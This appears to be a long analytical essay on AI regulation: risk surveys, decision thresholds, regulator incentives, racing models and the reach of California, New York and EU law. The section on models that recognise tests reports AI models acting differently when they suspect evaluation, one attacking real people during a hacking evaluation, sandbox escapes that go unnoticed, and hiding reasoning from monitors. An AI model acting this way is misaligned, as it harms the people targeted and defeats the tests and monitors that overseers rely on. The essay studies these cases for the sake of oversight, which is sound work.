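Laboratory staff, outside experts and the public expect different things from AI, but few surveys compare their answers to the same question about harm. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, both in August 2026. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The study's main findings are about capabilities, productivity and jobs, and do not include a probability of catastrophe.

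The best recent source on severe harm is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which the institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. When the panel started in 2025, its experts included 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. It also had 60 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The median probability they gave for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

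Another question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are probabilities for the whole world, so a regulator cannot compare them directly with p*, which is about one system.

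Answers also depend heavily on the question's wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are far above the 1% in the table, probably because "catastrophic" covered much smaller losses than the death of a tenth of humanity.

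Even the format of the answer can change the probability people report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute, in which the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples, so many respondents evidently had no settled probability to report.

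Polls about worry don't measure how likely people think an event is, because someone can worry about an event they think has a 1% chance, or not worry about one they think has a 20% chance. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* covers a YouGov poll for Anthropic of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last among their fears, at 27%, while 64% feared job losses.

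### Different information or different priors

Some of these gaps seem to come from differences in information. Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, and 59% of them say that AI cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues also find that people who expect AI to do more of their own job expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about as strong in one group as in the other. The groups seem to reason alike about unemployment but differ on what AI will be able to do. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, so the staff may have started out with different priors.

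The pace of progress could also explain part of the disagreement about catastrophe. As a rough illustration, if slow and rapid progress are the only two possibilities, the experts' medians for 2100 imply a 3.6% chance of catastrophe for someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and 9.2% for someone who gives it 90%. A leading laboratory has private evidence about the pace, which a regulator could obtain. Anthropic redacted some of this evidence from METR's report.

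Opinions about AI have also changed as events unfolded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice in nine months. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 because the public's estimates hardly changed. Shared evidence may therefore be bringing experts and superforecasters closer together, although the scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger.

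Sharing information has done much less to reduce disagreement about extreme harm. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who already disagreed. The concerned group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If both groups had started from the same prior, the concerned group's evidence would have had to favour catastrophe about 208 times more strongly than the sceptics' evidence did, and it is hard to think what that evidence could be.

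An earlier, larger tournament in 2022 paid 169 experts and superforecasters for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. After months of debate, their estimates of the risk from AI had not converged. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't settle which group is right.

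Experts disagree on more ordinary questions too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often give their best guesses. With so little evidence, different priors probably explain most of the disagreement about extreme harm, while different information probably explains more of the disagreement about capabilities.

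A regulator could investigate its own dispute with a developer more directly by showing the developer's evidence in confidence to its own experts and seeing whether their estimates move towards the developer's. It could also ask both sides how much more likely each result would be if the system were unsafe than if it were safe. If they give the same likelihood ratios but end up with different posteriors, as in the example with priors of 1% and 10%, then their priors differ or one of them is withholding information.

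A bet can also test whether the two share a prior. Suppose the developer thinks the system has a 3.9% chance of being unsafe, and the regulator thinks the chance is 30.8%. The developer will pay the regulator 5 if a later audit finds the system unsafe, and the regulator will pay the developer 1 if the audit finds it safe. The developer expects to gain 0.77 and the regulator 0.85, although the bet only moves money between them. If they shared a prior and differed only in their information, each should treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence that the bet is worse than it looked, and one of them should back out. If both still want the bet once each knows that the other does, they probably have different priors.

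Asking the regulator and developer about their beliefs cannot fully settle whether they share a prior. If both consider the same states possible, some model with a common prior will fit whatever they report about their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. Such a model can always explain their disagreement by assuming that someone has information nobody else has seen. In practice, a regulator can check whether the gap between their probabilities shrinks when the developer opens its files. If it doesn't, further disclosure will not end the dispute, and the law has to specify whose probability counts.

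## Where the payoffs come from

Disputes about whether to stop an AI system are often about payoffs as much as probabilities. Reasonable people can disagree by a factor of 100 about the ratio of benefit lost to harm prevented, which sets the threshold p*. With B = 1 and an intervention that works completely, the thresholds are:

| Harm from an unsafe system (H) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
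| 20 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that a system has a 2% chance of being unsafe, but the developer puts the harm at 20 and the regulator puts it at 200. Both expect society to lose 0.98 if the regulator intervenes. If the system goes ahead, the developer expects society to lose 0.4 and the regulator expects it to lose 4, so only the regulator favors intervening. More evidence about the system's safety will not end this dispute unless it moves the probability that the system is unsafe below 0.5% or above 4.8%.

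They don't have to agree on an exact figure for H. At 2%, intervening is better whenever the harm is more than 49 times the benefit (98% divided by 2%), so they only need to decide whether the harm is that large. They should also check that B measures what the intervention would give up. A delay that loses a tenth of the benefit and gives the developer time to remove the danger has a threshold of 0.5%, even if H is only 20.

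Extreme harms make the formula unstable because H is an average over everything an unsafe system might do. If most unsafe systems would do a harm of 20 but a few would do a harm of a million, those few could account for most of H.

| Share of unsafe systems that would do a harm of a million | Average harm | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,020 | 0.1% |

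Nobody has the evidence to choose between these rows. In the worst case, each doubling in the size of a disaster reduces its frequency by half or less, however large the disaster. The average harm is then infinite, and the regulator should stop every system. Real harms have some upper limit, but the answer then depends on where the regulator sets it. Malladi's hindsight rule has the same weakness. Very large benefits, such as cures for common diseases, cause the same problem in the other direction. Because there are no statistics on AI catastrophes, a legislature would have to decide how much benefit society should give up to avoid an unlikely disaster.

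### What the regulator wants

So far the regulator has weighed benefits and harms as society would, but officials have interests of their own. If an agency counts lost benefits at half their value, its threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. If it counts harms at half their value, the threshold rises to 9.1%. With these numbers, undercounting harms can do more damage, adding up to 0.91 to society's expected loss from a decision, compared with up to 0.49 for undercounting lost benefits.

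In Carpenter's model of the FDA, the agency loses reputation if a drug turns out to be dangerous and gains politically by satisfying patients who want it. The stronger the political demand, the sooner the agency is likely to approve the drug. Patients with no treatment lobby hardest, and those who already have an adequate drug stop lobbying. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and two drugs would each cure 40% of those who take them. The first drug satisfies 400 people, which leaves 600 still waiting, so the second satisfies only 240. The second would have to cure two-thirds of the remaining 600 to create as much demand as the first.

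Carpenter's example is AIDS. Protesters swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, and it approved the drug quickly. When patients were angry about the price of another drug, AZT, they protested at the New York Stock Exchange instead. An AI regulator could expect similar pressure from users of a popular product, but little from people who might benefit years later from a scientific discovery. But users may keep demanding better models after they get their first one, so later developers might not face the same disadvantage.

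Critics of the FDA argue that its incentives make it much too cautious. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, the victims of a harmful drug can be identified and may appear on television, while nobody can name the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. Approving a harmful drug is also a mistake that tends to be corrected, because people notice the harm. An article from the Hoover Institution makes a similar argument and cites former FDA commissioner Donald Kennedy, who held that individual officials are not wholly to blame for responding to such a system. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes a complaint from within the FDA that Congress had held more hearings to criticise approvals than the agency could count. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, thinks all regulatory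 agencies have this problem.

The argument is plausible, but hearings are evidence of pressure, not of how many good drugs the agency wrongly delayed. The argument also assumes that wrong approvals are easier to see than wrong refusals. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) studies the reverse case, in which the regulated firm is best placed to expose a mistake. The firm threatens to publicise any decision that was too tough and keeps quiet about those that were too generous. Able officials still follow the evidence because they are usually right, but less able ones are sometimes generous just to keep their mistakes hidden.

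Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. If officials fear for their professional reputations, longer terms should make them more willing to review prices when a company's costs are falling. If companies buy influence, longer terms should give them more reason to do so, and reviews should become rarer. The data contradicted the second prediction. When costs were lowest, a six-year term instead of a five-year one was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review. An extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. Fear for its reputation might also make an AI regulator short of experts too lenient, at least until a disaster exposed its mistaken approvals, because the developer would often know better than anyone whether a refusal was mistaken.

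The opposite fear is *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which is that a few firms each have a great deal at stake while each of the many consumers has little. Capture can happen without bribery if the agency depends on the firms' expertise or its staff hope to work for them. Advanced AI also meets three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, firms know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

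Some of the best evidence concerns regulators' career incentives. American law restricts what federal officials may do after leaving government if their base salary was above a certain level. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number with salaries just below that level, which suggests that they were protecting their chances of a private job. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, reports later results from this research. In agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, an estimated 49% of regulators responded to the incentive, giving up 7.4% of their potential pay. Regulators who moved to industry had started fewer enforcement actions and written rules that cost companies less. Together, these two findings suggest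 bias, although cheaper rules are not always worse.

In Charles-Cadogan's own model, a future job can also make an official favour risk. Suppose an official earns 1 and could leave for a package worth 1% of a company's value. If the company will certainly be worth 100, the official gains nothing by moving. If it is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, the official can stay in the bad case and move in the good one, gaining 0.25 on average, although the company's average value is the same. AI companies often pay partly in shares, so this incentive could be strong. Charles-Cadogan also cites research on credit ratings in which the prospect of a better job rewarded accurate work, so the revolving door does not always lead to leniency.

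Regulatory capture is hard to identify from results alone. Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gains by it, but large firms can win faster approvals just because the agency knows them better, as in Carpenter's model. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers can compare large and small firms with similar numbers of earlier applications. The large firms' advantage should shrink or disappear in that comparison if familiarity explains it.

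Excessive caution and capture can exist in the same agency, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. Short terms and limits on later employment are meant to prevent capture, but Leaver's results support longer terms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI laboratories, disclosure of private meetings, and technical staff who can check companies' claims. The technical staff look the most useful, because they would make the agency less dependent on industry and more confident in its tough decisions. An agency could also publish the values of B and H it uses, so that outsiders could see whether they drift.

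### When a rival takes over

The cost of intervening also depends on who replaces the developer that the regulator stops. Suppose a second developer steps in and causes an expected harm of 0.5. The regulator should now stop the first one only when

20p > (1 − p) + 0.5.

Adding p to both sides gives 21p > 1.5, so p* rises from 1/21 (4.8%) to 1.5/21 (7.1%). In general, if R is the expected harm from the replacement, the threshold is (B + R)/(B + eH). R = 2 would raise it to 14.3%.

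This calculation counts the rival's harm but none of its benefits. That might suit a national regulator if the rival is abroad and serves foreign customers but its accidents cross borders. If the rival would serve the same customers equally well, the threshold falls instead, because the regulator should choose the safer system. The rival's expected harm of 0.5 is equivalent to a 2.5% chance of a harm of 20, so the regulator should stop the first system whenever its probability of being unsafe is above 2.5%. The argument that somebody else will build the system anyway therefore supports leniency only if the other developer's system would be more dangerous or less useful.

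Rivals might also slow down voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to pace AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator.

Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

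The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety research. Let λ be the rate at which disasters occur once capabilities are ahead of safety, and assume for simplicity that it is constant. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). They are better off pacing together only if λ is at least that large. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because the rival's capability grows either way. The cost to its growth is (1 − g)α, so it slows down alone only if λ is higher than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the results are:

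| Rate of disasters (λ) | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

When λ is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. A regulator might need to do little more than assure each firm that the other will slow down too. When λ is below 0.5, the firms race however much a disaster would harm everyone else, because they stand to lose only their profits. A regulator has most reason to impose a limit in this range. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account. Faster safety research and more patient firms also help. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the firms may both race even when λ is above 1, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

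Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same figures and a discount rate of 3, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. An outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting internal progress, which is one argument against redacting that information. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can make a close race more dangerous, but rivals in their model cannot respond to each other's moves over time, whereas here the threat of a renewed race keeps each firm slow.

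If a regulator can stop only one firm, the effect depends on whether the two firms have been pacing or racing. Either way, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. If the firms have been pacing, it then slows down, so the replacement harm R may be small. If they have been racing, it continues at full speed, and the regulator has gained only a little time.

### When a rule for one company changes another's choices

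Rules can also change how companies in a supply chain divide safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The first company chooses how much safety to build in, the specialist can add more, and they share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version of the model, safer products earn more.

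Suppose they share revenue equally. The table shows what happens with no rule, with a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist's finished product, and with minimums of 0.5 for the general-purpose system and 1 for the finished product.

| | No rule | Rule for the specialist only | Rules for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the general-purpose system | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
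| General-purpose company's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The rule for the specialist can make the finished product less safe, even though the product was already safer than the minimum. The rule guarantees that the specialist will do the work, so the general-purpose company can stop contributing. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has that effect, and the lowest of them cuts the product's safety by a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one slightly above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every such game where neither company takes all the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

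When rules apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. Each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want a binding agreement with its business partners, so its request alone is not a sign of regulatory capture.

The model has no private information. Everyone knows the costs and can see how safe each product is, and the regulator can enforce its minimums. A regulator that could measure only the finished product could not enforce the rule for the general-purpose company, which is the rule that keeps regulation from backfiring. Laufer and colleagues also leave out competing developers, so their result is a warning about where to place a rule rather than a forecast of a particular law's effects.

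### What the developer stands to lose

A regulator can rely on a developer's word only if the developer would lose enough from a disaster. In the running example, the developer bears a fortieth of the harm, so it gains from releasing even a system it knows is unsafe. It would call the system safe whether or not it was, so the regulator learns nothing from the claim. If the developer bore more than a twentieth of the harm, it would lose by releasing a system it knew was unsafe, and the regulator could believe its claim.

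Developers usually have only an estimate of the danger, so they need a larger stake. Suppose a third of developers privately put the probability that their system is unsafe at 1%, a third at 8% and a third at 30%, and that these estimates are accurate. The regulator knows all this but cannot tell which estimate a given developer holds. Without advice, it would use the average, 13%, and block them all. Release is worth 1 to the developer, minus its share of any harm.

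| Share of harm the developer bears | Developers that recommend release | Average risk of the systems they recommend | Regulator's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fortieth | All | 13% | Block every system |
| Half | Those at 1% and 8% | 4.5% | Follow the advice |
| All | Those at 1% | 1% | Follow the advice |

Economists call such advice *cheap talk*, because the adviser loses nothing by giving it and nobody can check it. Here it becomes useful once developers bear more than a sixth of the harm, because those whose systems carry a 30% risk then admit the danger. The developer's and regulator's interests do not have to match exactly. When developers bear half the harm, those with an 8% risk still recommend systems that the regulator would rather block, but the average risk across all recommended systems stays just below 4.8%.

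The developer has the least at stake, relative to the harm, in the largest disasters. Suppose the company is worth 10, so it cannot lose more than that. It will then want to release a system whenever it thinks the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10%, whether the harm would be 10, 20 or 200. The regulator's threshold is 9.1% for a harm of 10, so the two nearly agree. For a harm of 200, the regulator's threshold is 0.5%, and the developer would accept 20 times as much risk. Its assurances are therefore less credible for catastrophes than for accidents it could pay for. Executives who fear for their own lives or reputations may be more careful than these figures imply, but a regulator has no good way to measure that.

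A developer that asks the regulator to stop its own system is more credible, because it gives up profit by asking. It is less credible when it warns about a competitor's system, because it gains if the regulator blocks that system, whether or not the system is dangerous. Calls for a pause that would bind everyone are harder to interpret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm prefers slowing down together only when the danger to its own profits is large enough, so its support would be evidence of real risk. But the model has only two firms, and nobody can enter the market. An established company might also support a pause because it would keep newcomers out.

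## What regulators can observe and what the law lets them do

A regulator that cannot take a developer's word needs evidence strong enough to move its belief across p*, and the legal authority to act when that happens. Both are scarce. The newest models are harder to test than earlier ones, and the main American state laws on advanced AI provide for collecting information but give no one the power to stop a release.

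### When a test can change the decision

Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and the regulator starts with a 2% probability that the system is unsafe. A flag raises the probability to 14%, and a pass lowers it to 0.5%. The 4.8% threshold for intervention lies between these figures, so the regulator should stop the system after a flag and allow it after a pass. Following the test cuts the regulator's expected loss from 0.40 to 0.18.

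If the test catches only 15% of unsafe systems, a flag raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 2% to 3%, and a pass lowers it to 1.9%. The regulator should allow the system either way, so it gains nothing from running the test. At this prior and false alarm rate, a test has to catch at least 24.5% of unsafe systems to affect the decision.

The regulator's prior belief about whether a system is safe matters as much as the test. The table shows the priors at which the test result determines what the regulator should do, assuming the test flags 10% of safe systems in every case.

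| Unsafe systems that the test flags | Priors at which the result decides |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% to 18.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% to 8.3% |
| 15% | 3.2% to 5.0% |

The regulator should allow a system whose estimated risk is below the range even if it fails the test, and stop one whose estimated risk is above the range even if it passes. If the regulator initially puts the chance that a system is unsafe at 10%, the test must catch about 60% of unsafe systems before a pass can justify release. A test can therefore justify stopping a system that looked safe without being accurate enough to justify releasing one that looked dangerous.

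### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test ends, so the test catches a smaller share of unsafe systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new evidence on this problem in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

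That figure alone doesn't reveal how much weaker the test has become. A model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway. For illustration, suppose an unsafe system notices 96% of tests, and that whenever it hides its behaviour the test flags it no more often than a safe system. Starting again from 80%, 10% and a prior of 2%, the results are:

| Share of noticed tests in which it hides | Unsafe systems flagged | Probability of "unsafe" after a flag | After a pass |
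|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 73% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 46% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| All | 13% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The same 96% is compatible with both an excellent test and a nearly useless one. A flag affects the decision unless the system hides in more than about 83% of the tests it notices.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to what a regulator needs. Its investigators look inside the model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test, and a judge scores how strongly those signs connect to something the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Even if an unsafe system hid its behaviour in all of those transcripts, the test would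 catch half of unsafe systems, and a flag would raise the probability that a system is unsafe to 9.2%.

But Anthropic published little about which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far, which is cheema's complaint. A pass is less reassuring if the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, and a flag is less alarming if the model becomes more reckless because it thinks nothing is real. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can investigate by suppressing the signals of test awareness and rerunning the test, but an outside regulator with only ordinary access cannot.

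There is already a case in which a developer could argue that a model's bad behaviour in a test was harmless. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

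The arithmetic supports them, within limits. Suppose the excuse is sometimes true and raises the share of safe systems that fail the test from 10% to 30%. A flagged system then has a 5.2% probability of being unsafe, still just above the threshold. The regulator could ignore a flag only if the excuse applied so widely that about a third of safe systems failed.

Regulators could rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring systems in use, but monitoring is getting harder too. AISI had models try to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without reading their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, whose maker AISI did not name, the figure was 32%.

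These figures overstate the danger in ordinary use. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Even then, the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps.

Reading a model's written reasoning is less useful when the model can reason without writing it down. 凤凰网 describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Both trends weaken a policy of releasing systems and withdrawing the harmful ones, because that policy depends on seeing the harm in time.

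### When closer monitoring produces less evidence

A regulator that insists on seeing everything a developer learns about its system's safety may cause the developer to investigate less. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) analyzes this problem for banks, whose regulators rely on the banks' own models of risk.

In the example, a bank owes 1, has 1 in cash plus other assets, and can invest the cash in a project that either pays 2 or fails. Four situations are equally likely, and at first nobody knows which one the bank is in.

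| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project's chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of the bank's other assets | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Society's gain from investing | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gain to the bank's owners | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.6 |

In situation 2, society loses from the investment, but the bank's owners gain because its lenders bear most of the loss if the project fails. The bank can do a full study, which identifies the situation, or a rough one, which reveals only whether it is situation 1. Without any study, the regulator would forbid the investment because it loses money on average.

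If the regulator sees every study, the bank chooses a rough study over a full one. After a full study, the regulator would permit the investment only in situation 4, and the owners would gain 0.15 on average. After a rough study that rules out situation 1, the regulator permits the investment in the other three, and the owners gain 0.185 on average. Society's average gain from the rough study is only 0.05.

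Suppose the regulator instead promises to look only at the rough study. The bank then carries out both studies, uses the rough one to get permission, and uses the full one to avoid investing in situation 3, where its owners would lose. Society's average gain rises to 0.10, double what it is when the regulator sees everything.

The conclusion reverses if the bank owes only 0.8. The owners would then lose more by investing in situation 3, so the bank carries out the full study even though the regulator will see it. Society gains 0.15, the maximum, and the regulator should look at everything. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that regulators should monitor closely when a firm gains either a great deal or very little from information. In the first case the firm will investigate anyway. In the second, the regulator would have to forgo monitoring so often to get the firm to investigate that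 it would learn little from what the firm found.

Regulators have good reason to worry about what banks do with studies they don't share. Leitner and Yilmaz cite research showing that German banks reported a lower risk of default for loans under their own models than for loans still under the older standard rules, but the loans with the lower reported risk defaulted more often.

The argument that a regulator should not look at a firm's private information is weaker for AI. It depends on the firm using that information to avoid some harmful projects, as the bank does in situation 3. The developer in the running example would release even a system it knew was unsafe, so the regulator would gain nothing by not looking at its private tests.

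The bank regulator in this model also cannot choose which study the bank carries out. An AI regulator could require particular tests, which would stop a developer from choosing the rough study. It could also run its own tests. Leitner and Yilmaz find that banks produce more information themselves when better public models exist, because staying ignorant no longer protects them as well. Testing by bodies such as AISI might likewise encourage developers to produce more information. Developers could still choose not to explore dangers that nobody had thought to include in the required tests.

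### Three laws as thresholds

Three laws cover the most powerful general-purpose models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. None sets a probability at which a regulator should step in, but each has conditions that serve as a threshold.

| | What the regulator sees | What triggers action | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | A breach of the law's duties | None |
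| New York, in force from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports | A breach of the law's duties | None |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents on request, and the model itself in an evaluation | A breach, or serious concern about a risk | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no approval before release |

California's *SB 53* places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that their models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally,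 by default every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so developers have little reason to leave things out for fear of helping rivals. But officials cannot check the conclusions in a summary without the underlying evidence, a problem that readers of METR's redacted report also faced.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. For most incidents, the law requires a report only when somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that campaigners want a lower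 reporting threshold, so that the law covers more incidents like the break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year. The law lets developers keep many near misses private, although these are the most useful data for a regulator estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $500 million. The penalty applies only if the developer failed to follow the procedure, however dangerous its system is. If a developer had filed everything correctly, but the state concluded from a confidential summary that its system had a 50% chance of being unsafe, the law would give the state no way to stop the developer.

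New York's law closely follows California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version also prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition would have set a belief threshold. American courts often judge whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, which is close to the expected-harm rule. The state dropped the prohibition when it amended the law, so a developer in New York, as in California, can release a system that officials believe is dangerous.

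Some supporters of these laws never meant them to stop releases. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may lock in ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out, because it relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. They also think the law needs stronger outside evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the prospect of AI fully automating AI research.

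This is a sensible defence of a first law, since a regulator that will soon know more should often wait. But the Office of Emergency Services doesn't decide whether a model can be released, so the legislature has to act on the evidence instead. That can take a year or more, and a developer may release several models in that time.

### The European Union's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers as its grounds for concern increase. The office can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents without suspecting anything. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a *systemic risk* (a large-scale risk from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model and demand the access it needs to do so, including to source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an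 evaluation by alerting the Commission if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

If the Commission has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk after an evaluation, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about a release.

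The sequence resembles doctors' separate thresholds for testing and treatment. Oddly, the clause on reducing risks requires serious and substantiated concern, while the clause on withdrawing a model has no separate standard. Courts would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal, the harsher measure, because European law requires measures to be proportionate.

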